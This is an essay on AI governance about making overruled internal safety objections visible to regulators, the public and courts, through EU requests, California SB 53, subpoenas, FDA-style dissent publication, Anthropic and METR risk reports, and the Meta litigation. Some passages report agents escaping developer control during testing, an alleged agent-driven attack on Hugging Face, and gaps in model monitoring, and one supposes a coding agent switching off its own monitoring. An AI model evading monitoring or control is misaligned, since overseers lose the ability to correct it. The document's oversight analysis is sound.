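The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients.

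OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about the summer's incidents. The Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the topics included security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. She did not mention internal objections, but the Office could add a standard question about them to every request without a change in the law.

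The Commission has threatened to go further. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September its spokesman said it could recall models in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it was still questioning the two companies in late November. This pace is normal for the Commission. Christoph compares it to enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened several cases in the first year but imposed no fines. A company deciding whether to release a model next week has more to fear from the eventual penalty than from a quick intervention.

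### California's confidential summaries

California requires routine filing, so officials don't have to know what to ask for, but the filing covers a narrow subject. Developers often use a new model internally before they release it, for example to write code or help with research. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

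The memo in the invented case falls outside this duty because it concerns what customers could do with the model. A warning that an internal coding agent might switch off its own monitoring would concern a subject the duty covers, but the company could still summarise its final assessment without mentioning that anyone had disagreed.

Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public-records law. This secrecy is sensible for documents that might explain how a model evades control, but it leaves few people who could respond to them. SB 53 expressly lets the Office pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. From January 2027 the Office must publish anonymised yearly statistics on critical safety incidents,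 which needn't cover the summaries.

An official who reads a worrying summary can do little about it. SB 53 gives the Office no right to demand the underlying tests, question the staff who ran them or delay a release. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, concludes that the Office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless somebody has broken the law. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to send a summary or sends a materially misleading one, but the maximum penalty is a hundredth of what the release was worth in the earlier example, so even perfect access would change little by itself.

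### What a subpoena can reach

SB 53 does not give the attorney general subpoena power, but other laws do. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, subpoena documents during an investigation without first filing a lawsuit. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. He served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

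Public descriptions of the subpoena's scope are general. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that it sought more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta had said he was watching whether AI companies complied with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights laws. OpenAI had also signed an unusual binding agreement with him when it restructured in 2025, which required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The records of such a committee are an obvious place to look for overruled findings.

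The subpoena produced little, according to the state. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, as announced in the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, brought under unfair competition and public nuisance law, alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoena with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Messages to outsiders are unlikely to contain internal objections. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack.

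These are allegations, and OpenAI may have good answers to them. But when the state sued, 47 days after the subpoena, it was still complaining that it lacked the records. The state is asking for an injunction, which could force the company to change how it tests models, a kind of power the Office of Emergency Services lacks. But the lawsuit came four months after the attack.

Investigators can ask a company to disclose objections they don't already know about, as Alabama's attorney general has done. His office announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August as part of an investigation under the state's deceptive trade practices law (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) orders the company to name everyone working for it who has complained or voiced worries about whether its model tests were safe and secure, and to produce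 every document about those complaints.

The wording isn't limited to the Hugging Face attack. The rest of the subpoena covers several ways a company could avoid disclosing records. OpenAI has to produce drafts as well as final versions, which could reveal that somebody softened a memo. It has to list each document it withholds as privileged, with the author, recipients and subject. If a document no longer exists, the company must say who destroyed it, when and why.

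The subpoena's drawback is that it requires a company to compile a list of the employees who objected. An engineer who knows that raising a concern will put her name and contact details in a government file may prefer to raise it in conversation, leaving no written record. Investigators would do better to request the objections first, with job titles in place of names, and ask for names only when they need to speak to someone.

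Officials could legally issue a subpoena before a release if they had grounds to suspect a breach of law. In the hypothetical case they had none, because nobody had told them about the filter.

### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have given officials stronger access, but it later rewrote the law along Californian lines. The June version would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Officials would have seen the company's rules for testing and release, but not whether managers had overruled anyone while applying them. The Act's faster incident reports are unlikely to reveal this either, because a weakness found in the laboratory would not ordinarily count as an incident.

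Illinois relies more on the private auditors who will examine large developers from 2028. An auditor is more likely than an official to find a record of dissent because she is already working through the company's files, but a yearly audit may take place months after a release. Huxiu notes that the Illinois act expressly covers developing models as well as deploying them, although its main disclosure duties still depend on deployment. This wording gives Illinois a better argument than Brussels has for asking about unreleased models.

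Both states' attorneys general can also issue subpoenas under general consumer protection laws, as Alabama's attorney general did. New York's new enforcement unit will probably do more than any reporting duty to open up records of internal dissent, because it gives the state people who can draft the questions and understand the answers.

### What officials could do with the records

A regulator with access to several companies' records can notice things that no single company can. Suppose the executives in the invented case write that account monitoring will catch serious misuse, and the official has just read that monitoring at two other developers missed most requests that users had split into pieces. She can't show the company its competitors' files, but she can ask for evidence that its own monitoring does better. If the company has that evidence, the release can go ahead. An informed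 official would have read the safety team's concerns without the team having to persuade a judge or a newspaper, and the method for defeating the filter would stay secret.

Regulators need officials who understand the tests, and they have too few of them. Christoph describes the AI Office unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. America's nuclear regulator had about 2,800 employees in 2020. SB 53 sets no staffing level or budget for the work of the Office of Emergency Services, and LawAI says both that office and the attorney general need specialist expertise.

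The regulator's workload depends largely on what companies have to file. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 developers each filed 20 dissent records a year and an expert needed two weeks to assess each one. The regulator would need about 27 full-time experts. If companies filed only disagreements about catastrophic risk, and these made up a tenth of the total, it would need three. This suggests that a narrow duty with competent readers is better than a broad one that produces more records than the regulator can assess.

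Expert staff also move between the regulator and the companies. One writer who contributed to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group now works at OpenAI. Such moves increase the risk of capture, in which officials come to see matters as the companies do, though they don't show that anyone's judgement is biased. A regulator that refused to hire from this small pool would have few candidates. Confidential filing makes capture harder to detect, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials ignored a serious warning. Publishing a yearly count of the warnings received and the actions taken would help without revealing secrets.

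Regulators can supervise a company better with its original records than with management's summaries of them. A summary can describe a test accurately and still omit that the head of biological safeguards wanted to delay the release. Requiring companies to hand over the original objection would prevent such omissions, but it would also make staff somewhat less candid. The US Food and Drug Administration faces a similar problem with companies' internal quality audits. Under its policy, inspectors don't normally read the audit reports during routine inspections, because the agency wants companies to keep auditing themselves frankly. Inspectors can still examine the factory and its other records, and the agency can seek the audit reports in targeted investigations or in court.

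Letting regulators request dissent records only on serious matters, while leaving most internal criticism alone, would suit Europe better than California, because the EU's AI Office can test a model itself. California's officials have no such power under SB 53, and dissent records may be their only sign that something is wrong.

A regulator who receives a warning but can't act on it may make matters worse. After an accident, the company could say that it had told the state about the problem and the state did nothing. The European penalties are large enough to avoid this if officials use them. If staff wrote down four findings in five, the company in the earlier example would expect to lose money by overruling them once the chance of the maximum fine, about $510 million, exceeded about one in four. But the company can be fined only if it breaks the Act, and overruling staff may be lawful.

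### What a clause on dissent records would have to say

A workable clause could contain the following rules, in plain words.

1. If management rejects all or part of a written safety recommendation about catastrophic risk, the developer must send the dissent record to the regulator within one business day. This applies to internal use as well as release.
2. The record must contain the staff's own words, unchanged. Management gives its reasons in a separate document.
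3. If there has been no such disagreement, a senior executive and the head of each testing team must sign a statement to that effect before release.
4. The developer may not release the model until ten business days after filing, unless the regulator agrees sooner. Urgent security fixes are exempt.
5. The regulator may demand the test results, repeat the tests and speak to the authors without their managers present.
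6. The regulator may extend the delay by up to 30 days if it explains in writing why the danger is serious and why management's reasons don't answer it. The developer may appeal to a court at once.
7. The record identifies authors by job title and is exempt from public-records law. The regulator publishes yearly totals of filings and delays.
8. Overruling staff is not an offence. Concealing, altering or failing to file a record is, and the maximum fine depends on the developer's revenue.

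In the invented case, the company would have to file by 9 June and could release the model on 23 June, eight days later than planned. If a two-month delay costs $100 million, spread evenly, eight days cost about $13 million. That is a lot to lose over a mistaken finding, so the clause covers only catastrophic risks and lets the regulator end the wait early.

The signed statement is meant for the team leader who would otherwise raise the problem only on a call. It exposes her to blame if she signs falsely, but it also gives her a reason to insist on a written answer, and her managers can't easily hold that against her. The rule against punishing a decision to overrule staff is meant to make managers less nervous about what their staff write. Managers could still worry about lawsuits, and a separate rule is needed on whether sending a record to a regulator would waive legal privilege.

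If officials don't respond within ten business days, the release goes ahead. They should then have to record why they didn't intervene, so that the company can't later present their silence as approval.

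## Publishing safety findings that management overruled

A regulator that receives a dissent record can ignore it without anyone noticing. If the company had to publish the record, customers, investors, journalists and rival experts could see that it had overruled its own staff. But many more people would also learn which staff objected and, in some cases, how to exploit the weakness those staff found.

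None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to publish an overruled finding, meaning a safety conclusion or recommendation that management decided not to follow. California comes closest, because it requires developers to publish their assessment results and forbids them to mislead people about catastrophic risk.

### What California makes developers publish

SB 53 requires two kinds of public document. The first is the framework, in which a large frontier developer describes its general approach to catastrophic risk. According to the Act's text, as archived by AGORA, the framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's risk thresholds, its use of outside assessors and its internal governance. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that had promised written answers to safety objections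 could therefore drop the promise, but it would have to disclose and justify the change.

The second document is a transparency report, due by the day the developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must give only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large ones must also summarize their risk assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can include this information in the longer "system card" that many companies already publish with a model.

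In the hypothetical case, the summary must cover the failed filter test but probably not the recommendation to delay. The recommendation is advice about how to respond to a test result, and the company would have to mention it only if its own framework made handling objections a required step.

The rules on redaction don't close this gap, because they cover only material cut from a document. Developers may redact for national security and legal compliance as well as on the grounds described earlier, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, as far as they safely can. An alert reader could learn a good deal from a note like "we have removed two paragraphs on a method for defeating a filter". But if the company writes a summary that never mentions the objection, it has no redaction to explain.

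### When leaving out an objection is misleading

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements extends to statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. For large developers, it also extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't cover a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators added that exception during negotiations and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

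The Act has been in force only since January 2026, so the best guide to the word "misleading" is older law on what companies tell investors. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company doesn't break the main rule against misleading investors merely by staying silent, but can break it with a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it omits.

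*Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) is closer to the invented case. The Court said that a company's statement of opinion can mislead if it leaves out facts about how the company formed that opinion. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will assume that its lawyers didn't advise otherwise. But the company needn't mention that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues had none.

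California's courts don't have to read SB 53 the same way. If they did, the outcome would depend on how the company worded its report and on who had objected.

| Sentence in the transparency report | Misleading? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Testing found a weakness in one safeguard, and we judged the remaining risk acceptable." | Probably not | It is true and doesn't suggest that the testers agreed |
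| "After review by our internal experts, we concluded that our safeguards are adequate." | Quite possibly | Readers will assume that the experts in charge of the filter agreed |
| "Our biological safeguards team supports this release." | Yes | The head of testing recommended a delay |
| "We know of no significant weakness in our filters." | Yes | The team had found one and reported it |

The company could still defend the second sentence by showing that it was reasonable and made in good faith. Executives who had tested their account monitoring and seen it work would have a strong defence. If they had only hoped it would work, they might be sincere but still fail the reasonableness test.

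The attorney general would first have to learn of the objection, most likely from an employee who reported the statement as false. The ban also gives companies a reason to say less, because a developer that describes its internal debate in detail is more likely to get something wrong than one that writes a single bland sentence. The compulsory summaries set a minimum for what companies must disclose, but that minimum is low.

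### How US drug review publishes disagreement

American drug regulation goes much further. When a company applies to sell a new drug, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) write separate reviews of, for example, the clinical results and the statistics. Senior officials can overrule them. Since the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, the agency has had to publish the file if it approves the drug.

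The rule is now in section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code (2020). The file must contain a summary review that notes "disagreements with the applicant and within the review team and how they were resolved" and explains any refusal to concur. A division or office director who disagrees with the summary must add a separate review. A scientific review is considered the reviewer's work and "shall not be altered by management or the reviewer once final".

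The FDA must publish the summary review within 48 hours of approval, unless it needs redaction, and the whole file within 30 days if the drug's active ingredient is new. The file lists officials who took part in the decision only if they consent, and trade secrets stay confidential.

This covers almost everything in the dissent record described earlier, including the objector's words and management's reasons. The rule also doesn't depend on anyone choosing to object. Reviewers in every discipline have to write a review, so they record any criticism as part of their ordinary work.

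### Two overruled drug reviews

Eteplirsen is a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Its manufacturer, Sarepta, relied mainly on a study of twelve patients. In a later group, the drug raised levels of the missing muscle protein from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of normal. The FDA's review team considered this increase too small to predict any benefit, and Ellis Unger, the director of the office responsible, recommended rejection.

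Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled them. Unger appealed inside the agency, calling the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo". Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, chaired the board that heard the appeal and shared his doubts about the evidence. The commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock, and the agency approved the drug on 19 September 2016. It published the memos from all sides within days.

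Some insurers refused to pay. Anthem announced in October that it didn't consider the drug medically necessary. Sarepta still sold about $155 million of it in 2017. The company later missed the FDA's 2021 deadline for a trial to confirm that the drug worked.

It is hard to credit the published memos with Anthem's refusal, because the review team had already criticised the evidence in papers for a public advisory meeting in April, and the study results were also public. The memos added who had overruled the team and why. For instance, they showed that officials had discussed whether Sarepta could afford to continue its research without an approval. Such details help in judging the decision, but an insurer doesn't need them to decide whether the drug works.

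The FDA published an internal dissent about aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, before deciding whether to approve the drug. Biogen had stopped two large trials in March 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. It later found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on placebo, while the other trial showed no benefit. The FDA's clinical reviewers were favourable, but Tristan Massie, an agency statistician, argued that the evidence was inadequate. The agency released his review with its papers for an advisory meeting in November 2020. None of the eleven outside advisers voted to accept the successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked.

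The FDA approved aducanumab anyway on 7 June 2021, because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Patrizia Cavazzoni, by then head of the drug centre, backed the decision over the objections of the agency's biostatistics office. The agency published the internal memos about two weeks later.

By that time three advisers had resigned in protest. Over the next year, large hospitals declined to give the drug, a congressional inquiry began, and Medicare limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen earned $3 million from the drug in 2021 and abandoned it in 2024. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power to require companies to start confirmatory trials before approval.

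Most of this had causes other than publication. The advisers had voted in public, and they resigned before the memos came out. Biogen's initial price of $56,000 a year alarmed those who might have to pay it. Medicare officials examined the trials themselves. The news site STAT, not the published file, revealed an unusually close relationship between Biogen and a senior FDA official. But Massie's review gave the advisers a detailed opposing case before they voted, which is probably publication's clearest contribution in either episode.

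Neither drug lost its approval because of a published dissent. Aducanumab failed commercially because Medicare, the main insurer for Alzheimer's patients, refused to pay for it in ordinary use. Eteplirsen had no comparable single payer and stayed on sale for years. For AI models, a few large customers, such as governments, banks or cloud companies, could fill Medicare's role by refusing a model after reading that the developer's own testers had wanted to delay it.

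### Why the drug rule does not transfer directly

Massie and Unger worked for the regulator. If a scientist at Biogen had told her managers that the drug didn't work, the 2007 Act wouldn't have required anyone to publish her memo. The exact equivalent in AI regulation would be a rule requiring the AI Office to publish disagreements among its own evaluators. That rule wouldn't cover the findings of AI companies' internal safety staff, who are in the same position as the Biogen scientist.

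A duty to publish overruled safety findings would give AI company executives more reason than FDA managers have to keep objections out of writing. An FDA manager who overrules a reviewer may be embarrassed, but the agency loses no sales. An AI company could lose customers, and plaintiffs could quote the published finding in court. Its executives also have more ways to keep objections out of writing, because they decide who gets promoted.

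The reviewers' experience offers some encouragement that staff will write candidly even when they expect publication. Massie wrote a blunt review four years after the eteplirsen memos made headlines, when he had good reason to expect outsiders to read it. But he is only one statistician, and he had civil service protection.

Drug companies' press releases also show how much a business may omit when it writes its own summary. Until 2025 the FDA normally kept its rejection letters confidential, so the public relied on the manufacturer's announcement. Lurie and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2015) compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The releases contained only 14 per cent of the statements in the letters, and in 18 per cent of cases the company issued no release. SB 53 also relies on developers' own summaries, but its ban on misleading statements and its list of compulsory contents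 should make them fuller than a press release.

Legislators could still apply part of the drug rule to AI companies fairly easily. They could require each testing team to write a final review of every model, even if the team has no objections, and protect the review from later changes like any other dissent record. Whether to publish the reviews is a separate decision.

### What Anthropic publishes voluntarily

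Among AI developers, Anthropic has published an unusual amount about its own risk assessments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has since replaced the October 2024 policy, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Staff with relevant expertise draft the report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read both and make the decision. They then send the report, the comments and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its mission.

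A safety researcher's written criticism should therefore reach the board even if the chief executive rejects it, which is more than SB 53 requires. The policy doesn't commit the company to publishing the comments, but the company must show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can complain if the public version leaves out too much.

Anthropic has published internal criticism at least once. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would, acting on their own, contribute to a later catastrophe. The company released the report with a review by two named employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and another by METR. A company could publish an overruled finding in the same format. The pilot report was an easy case, though, because it was a practice run and concluded that the risk was very low.

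Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) included a review by Claude, the company's own model, of its misalignment assessment. But Claude isn't an employee whose advice management has to accept or reject.

The company did disclose embarrassing facts in the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the most serious one. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rated its answers. About 50,000 people had access. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists other admissions, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored.

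Anthropic deserves credit for these disclosures, which count against the view that developers publish only good news. But as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, Anthropic didn't notice the missing filters until late in the period. Admitting an oversight is easier than admitting that executives went ahead despite a warning. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

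### What METR saw and the public did not

METR has read unredacted versions of several Anthropic reports, so its reviews give some idea of how much a public version can leave out.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the company's safeguards. Based on examples that appeared only in the internal version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

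Someone who read only the public report would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring. The review corrected that impression without disclosing the examples. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but according to Jurkovic and colleagues, it made no redactions and its comments changed none of their conclusions.

A second review, published on 5 November, drew on far more information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August to late October METR received test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and could interview researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

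This time the public saw much less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and publish a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Greater access gave METR better grounds for its judgement but made that judgement harder for the public to check.

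A discrepancy between the public and private versions of the August report is a useful test of the Californian ban. Brinsa reports that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

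The public sentence matched the central estimate, so Anthropic could argue that it was reasonable and made in good faith. But it left out an uncertainty that many readers would have wanted to know about. A court might never consider these points, because faster research isn't itself one of the catastrophic risks that SB 53 defines. The omitted doubt was also the company's own, not an objection that managers had overruled. Still, if developers can lawfully leave out their own doubts, they can probably leave out a dissenting employee's too.

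### Objections to publication

Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as the method for getting past the bioweapons filter. So are gaps in monitoring, which Anthropic described specifically only in the unredacted report, according to ai.rud.is. The danger is a good reason to withhold those details, but a weak reason to withhold the fact that the head of testing recommended a delay, because that fact doesn't tell anyone how to cause harm.

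Trade secrets are harder to separate from the finding. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions in November made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If faster progress is dangerous, commercial interest and public safety are both reasons to withhold those details, and an outsider can't easily tell which one led to a particular redaction.

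Mistaken objections would be published too. In the earlier calculation, suppose that staff write down four in five of their findings and that the company must publish every written finding it overrules. If each publication costs the company $500 million, whether or not the staff were right, overruling a finding has an expected cost of $400 million and brings in $100 million. Management would then give in to every objection, including the mistaken ones.

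Now suppose the company publishes its evidence next to the objection, and readers can recognise when an objection is mistaken. Publishing a mistaken objection then costs the company only $50 million. The expected cost of overruling a mistaken finding falls to $40 million, so management goes ahead, while the expected cost of overruling a sound one remains $400 million. Publication therefore deters management from overruling sound findings but not mistaken ones, provided that staff still write down more than one in five objections. If the company redacts the evidence, readers can't tell the difference and the first result applies again.

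Named authors face another kind of pressure. An engineer whose objection made the news could find it hard to get her next job, even if the company published only her job title. But the publicity could also protect her, because people would notice if the company dismissed her a month later. Some people would welcome that protection and others would hate the attention, so the FDA's practice of asking for consent is sensible. The request should come from someone other than her manager.

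The hardest problem is a report that managers have drafted so that no disagreement appears. They can do this without being dishonest. Under its policy, Anthropic uses internal comments to improve the report, so the next draft may fix a problem that a critic found and leave no record of the criticism. Readers then see a better report but never learn that the first version was wrong. Less scrupulous managers could keep circulating drafts until staff were too tired to keep objecting.

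METR partly addressed this problem when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026. Anthropic was expected to revise the report in response, so METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. A law could similarly require developers to keep the testing team's first complete review and publish it, or a summary of it, with the final version.

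### Comparing the remedies

Legislators could reduce these problems by limiting when a developer has to publish, or how much.

| Remedy | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | The whole objection, after engineers have fixed the flaw | The model is already in use |
| Summary approved by the dissenter | What staff advised, and management's answer | Managers may press the dissenter to approve a weak version |
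| Count of overruled findings | How often it happens | A low number is ambiguous |
| Outside reader's statement | Whether the withheld material matters | The public has to trust the reader |

Computer security offers a model for delaying publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. On that timetable, the company in the invented case would publish the objection by 13 September, 90 days after the release. The fixed date matters because a rule that allowed secrecy until the flaw was repaired would reward slow repairs. Details that would still be dangerous in September could stay redacted.

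Delayed publication doesn't help the people who use the model in July, but it keeps much of the deterrent against overruling safety findings, because the executives know on 8 June that their decision will become public. The strength of that deterrent depends on whether they expect to still be running the company when the findings are published, and whether customers will still care by then.

The developer can publish a summary approved by the dissenter on the day of release. In the invented case, it might read: "The head of biological safeguards testing recommended a two-month delay because a filter failed a test. The chief executive rejected this because account monitoring should catch serious misuse." That gives an attacker nothing useful. If the two sides can't agree on the wording, the developer should have to publish both versions. Dissenters need protection from retaliation for this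 to work, and even then some will sign whatever their manager gives them.

Publishing only counts is the safest option for staff but the least informative. A company that reports no overruled findings may have cooperative managers or frightened employees, and the nuclear regulator's internal review raised the same difficulty about its own totals. Counts are more informative when published with the total number of recommendations. Four overruled out of forty would suggest that the team speaks up and usually wins. The total would also show when a company has no overruled findings because staff made no recommendations.

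METR already uses the last remedy in the table. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. A similar statement about overruled findings would take a sentence or two, and readers could see at once if the examiner had refused to make it. The statement would have to come from an examiner whom the company can't dismiss for an unwelcome answer.

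For catastrophic risks, the best combination would be for the company to publish a count of overruled findings and an approved summary on the day of release, then the redacted objection within 90 days. It would also give the full record to the regulator in confidence. Executives could still overrule the memo about the filter, but they would know that a bank or a government department might read two sentences about it on 15 June and ask for the evidence that account monitoring works.

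## Internal safety documents as evidence in lawsuits

A lawsuit can force an AI company to hand over an entire safety memo, including parts it could redact from a published report. Damages can far exceed SB 53's fines, and plaintiffs don't have to persuade a regulator to act. However, they can usually sue only after someone has been harmed. The litigation over Meta's research on young users is the best evidence of what such suits achieve and how companies protect themselves.

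### How a warning reaches a jury

Suppose that six months after the release in the hypothetical case, a criminal gets past the filter and uses the model to help make a toxin that injures 40 people. The victims sue the developer in California. The safety team's memo has to get through six stages before a jury reads it.

1. A judge decides whether the claim can go ahead. She assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then give them a remedy. The plaintiffs haven't seen any internal documents yet, so they have to rely on news reports, public statements and former employees.
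2. The company has to preserve relevant documents, but generally only from the point when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. On 8 June there are no victims, so an ordinary policy of deleting old chats could lawfully remove the executives' discussion of the memo.
3. The plaintiffs use discovery to demand documents and question employees under oath. They can ask for every internal criticism of the filter without knowing that the memo exists.
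4. The company withholds whatever it considers privileged and lists it in a log. The plaintiffs can challenge an entry, and the judge may read the document in private before ruling.
5. The judge issues a protective order, which lets the company mark documents as confidential. The plaintiffs' lawyers can use those documents in the case but can't publish them.
6. The case goes to trial, or the two sides settle.

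The last two stages keep most internal documents from becoming public. Outsiders can normally see a confidential document only if someone files it with an important motion or shows it at trial, and even then a judge may seal it. Only about one in a hundred federal civil cases reaches trial. When a case settles, the plaintiffs' lawyers often have to return or destroy the remaining confidential documents.

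If the memo does reach the jury, it proves that people in the company knew about the weakness before the release. Plaintiffs who claim negligence or a failure to warn have to show that the company knew or should have known of the danger, and a dated memo is much better evidence than an expert's opinion about what a careful company would have noticed.

The memo can also support punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. In California the plaintiffs need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. A corporation pays only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct or approved it. A dissent record that names the chief executive as the decision-maker would show that involvement, but a warning that never got past a team leader might not. In *Grimshaw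 v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages on evidence that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable.

Written reasons can help the defence too, if they show the jury that the executives tested their account monitoring before they overruled the memo.

### What Meta's researchers found

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee, leaked thousands of pages of internal research to the *Wall Street Journal*. In one slide from 2019, researchers told colleagues that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces the states' investigation to the newspaper's reports on the leak. So the plaintiffs got their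 first documents from an employee rather than through discovery.

Later lawsuits revealed more research. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media's Mental Health Impact*, relaying a Reuters report, describes US school districts' claim that Meta halted a 2020 study after it found evidence of harm. People in the study who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it ended the project because the method was flawed.

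Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told a Tennessee jury in July 2026 about one of Meta's largest internal studies, which recorded harmful experiences among Instagram's youngest users. He testified that the company restricted the findings internally and didn't disclose them publicly (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*).

### What the lawyers told them to change

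The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 under the District's consumer protection law. During discovery, Meta handed over four documents in which researchers described advice from the company's lawyers, then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court summarised the documents in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* of 23 October 2025.

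In the first two, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their work showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research into teenage mental health. The fourth was about a presentation on harmful content that researchers planned to give to executives. The fourth matters most for safety staff, because if lawyers can change a finding before it reaches executives, the executives can later say truthfully that nobody warned them.

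Williams ordered Meta to produce the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications in which a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. Courts in the District extend the exception to some other serious misconduct. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability in related litigation, which had begun the month before the earliest of the four documents. She did not decide whether Meta had done so. She also rejected the District's argument that Meta had given up its privilege by publicly denying that it buried unwelcome research.

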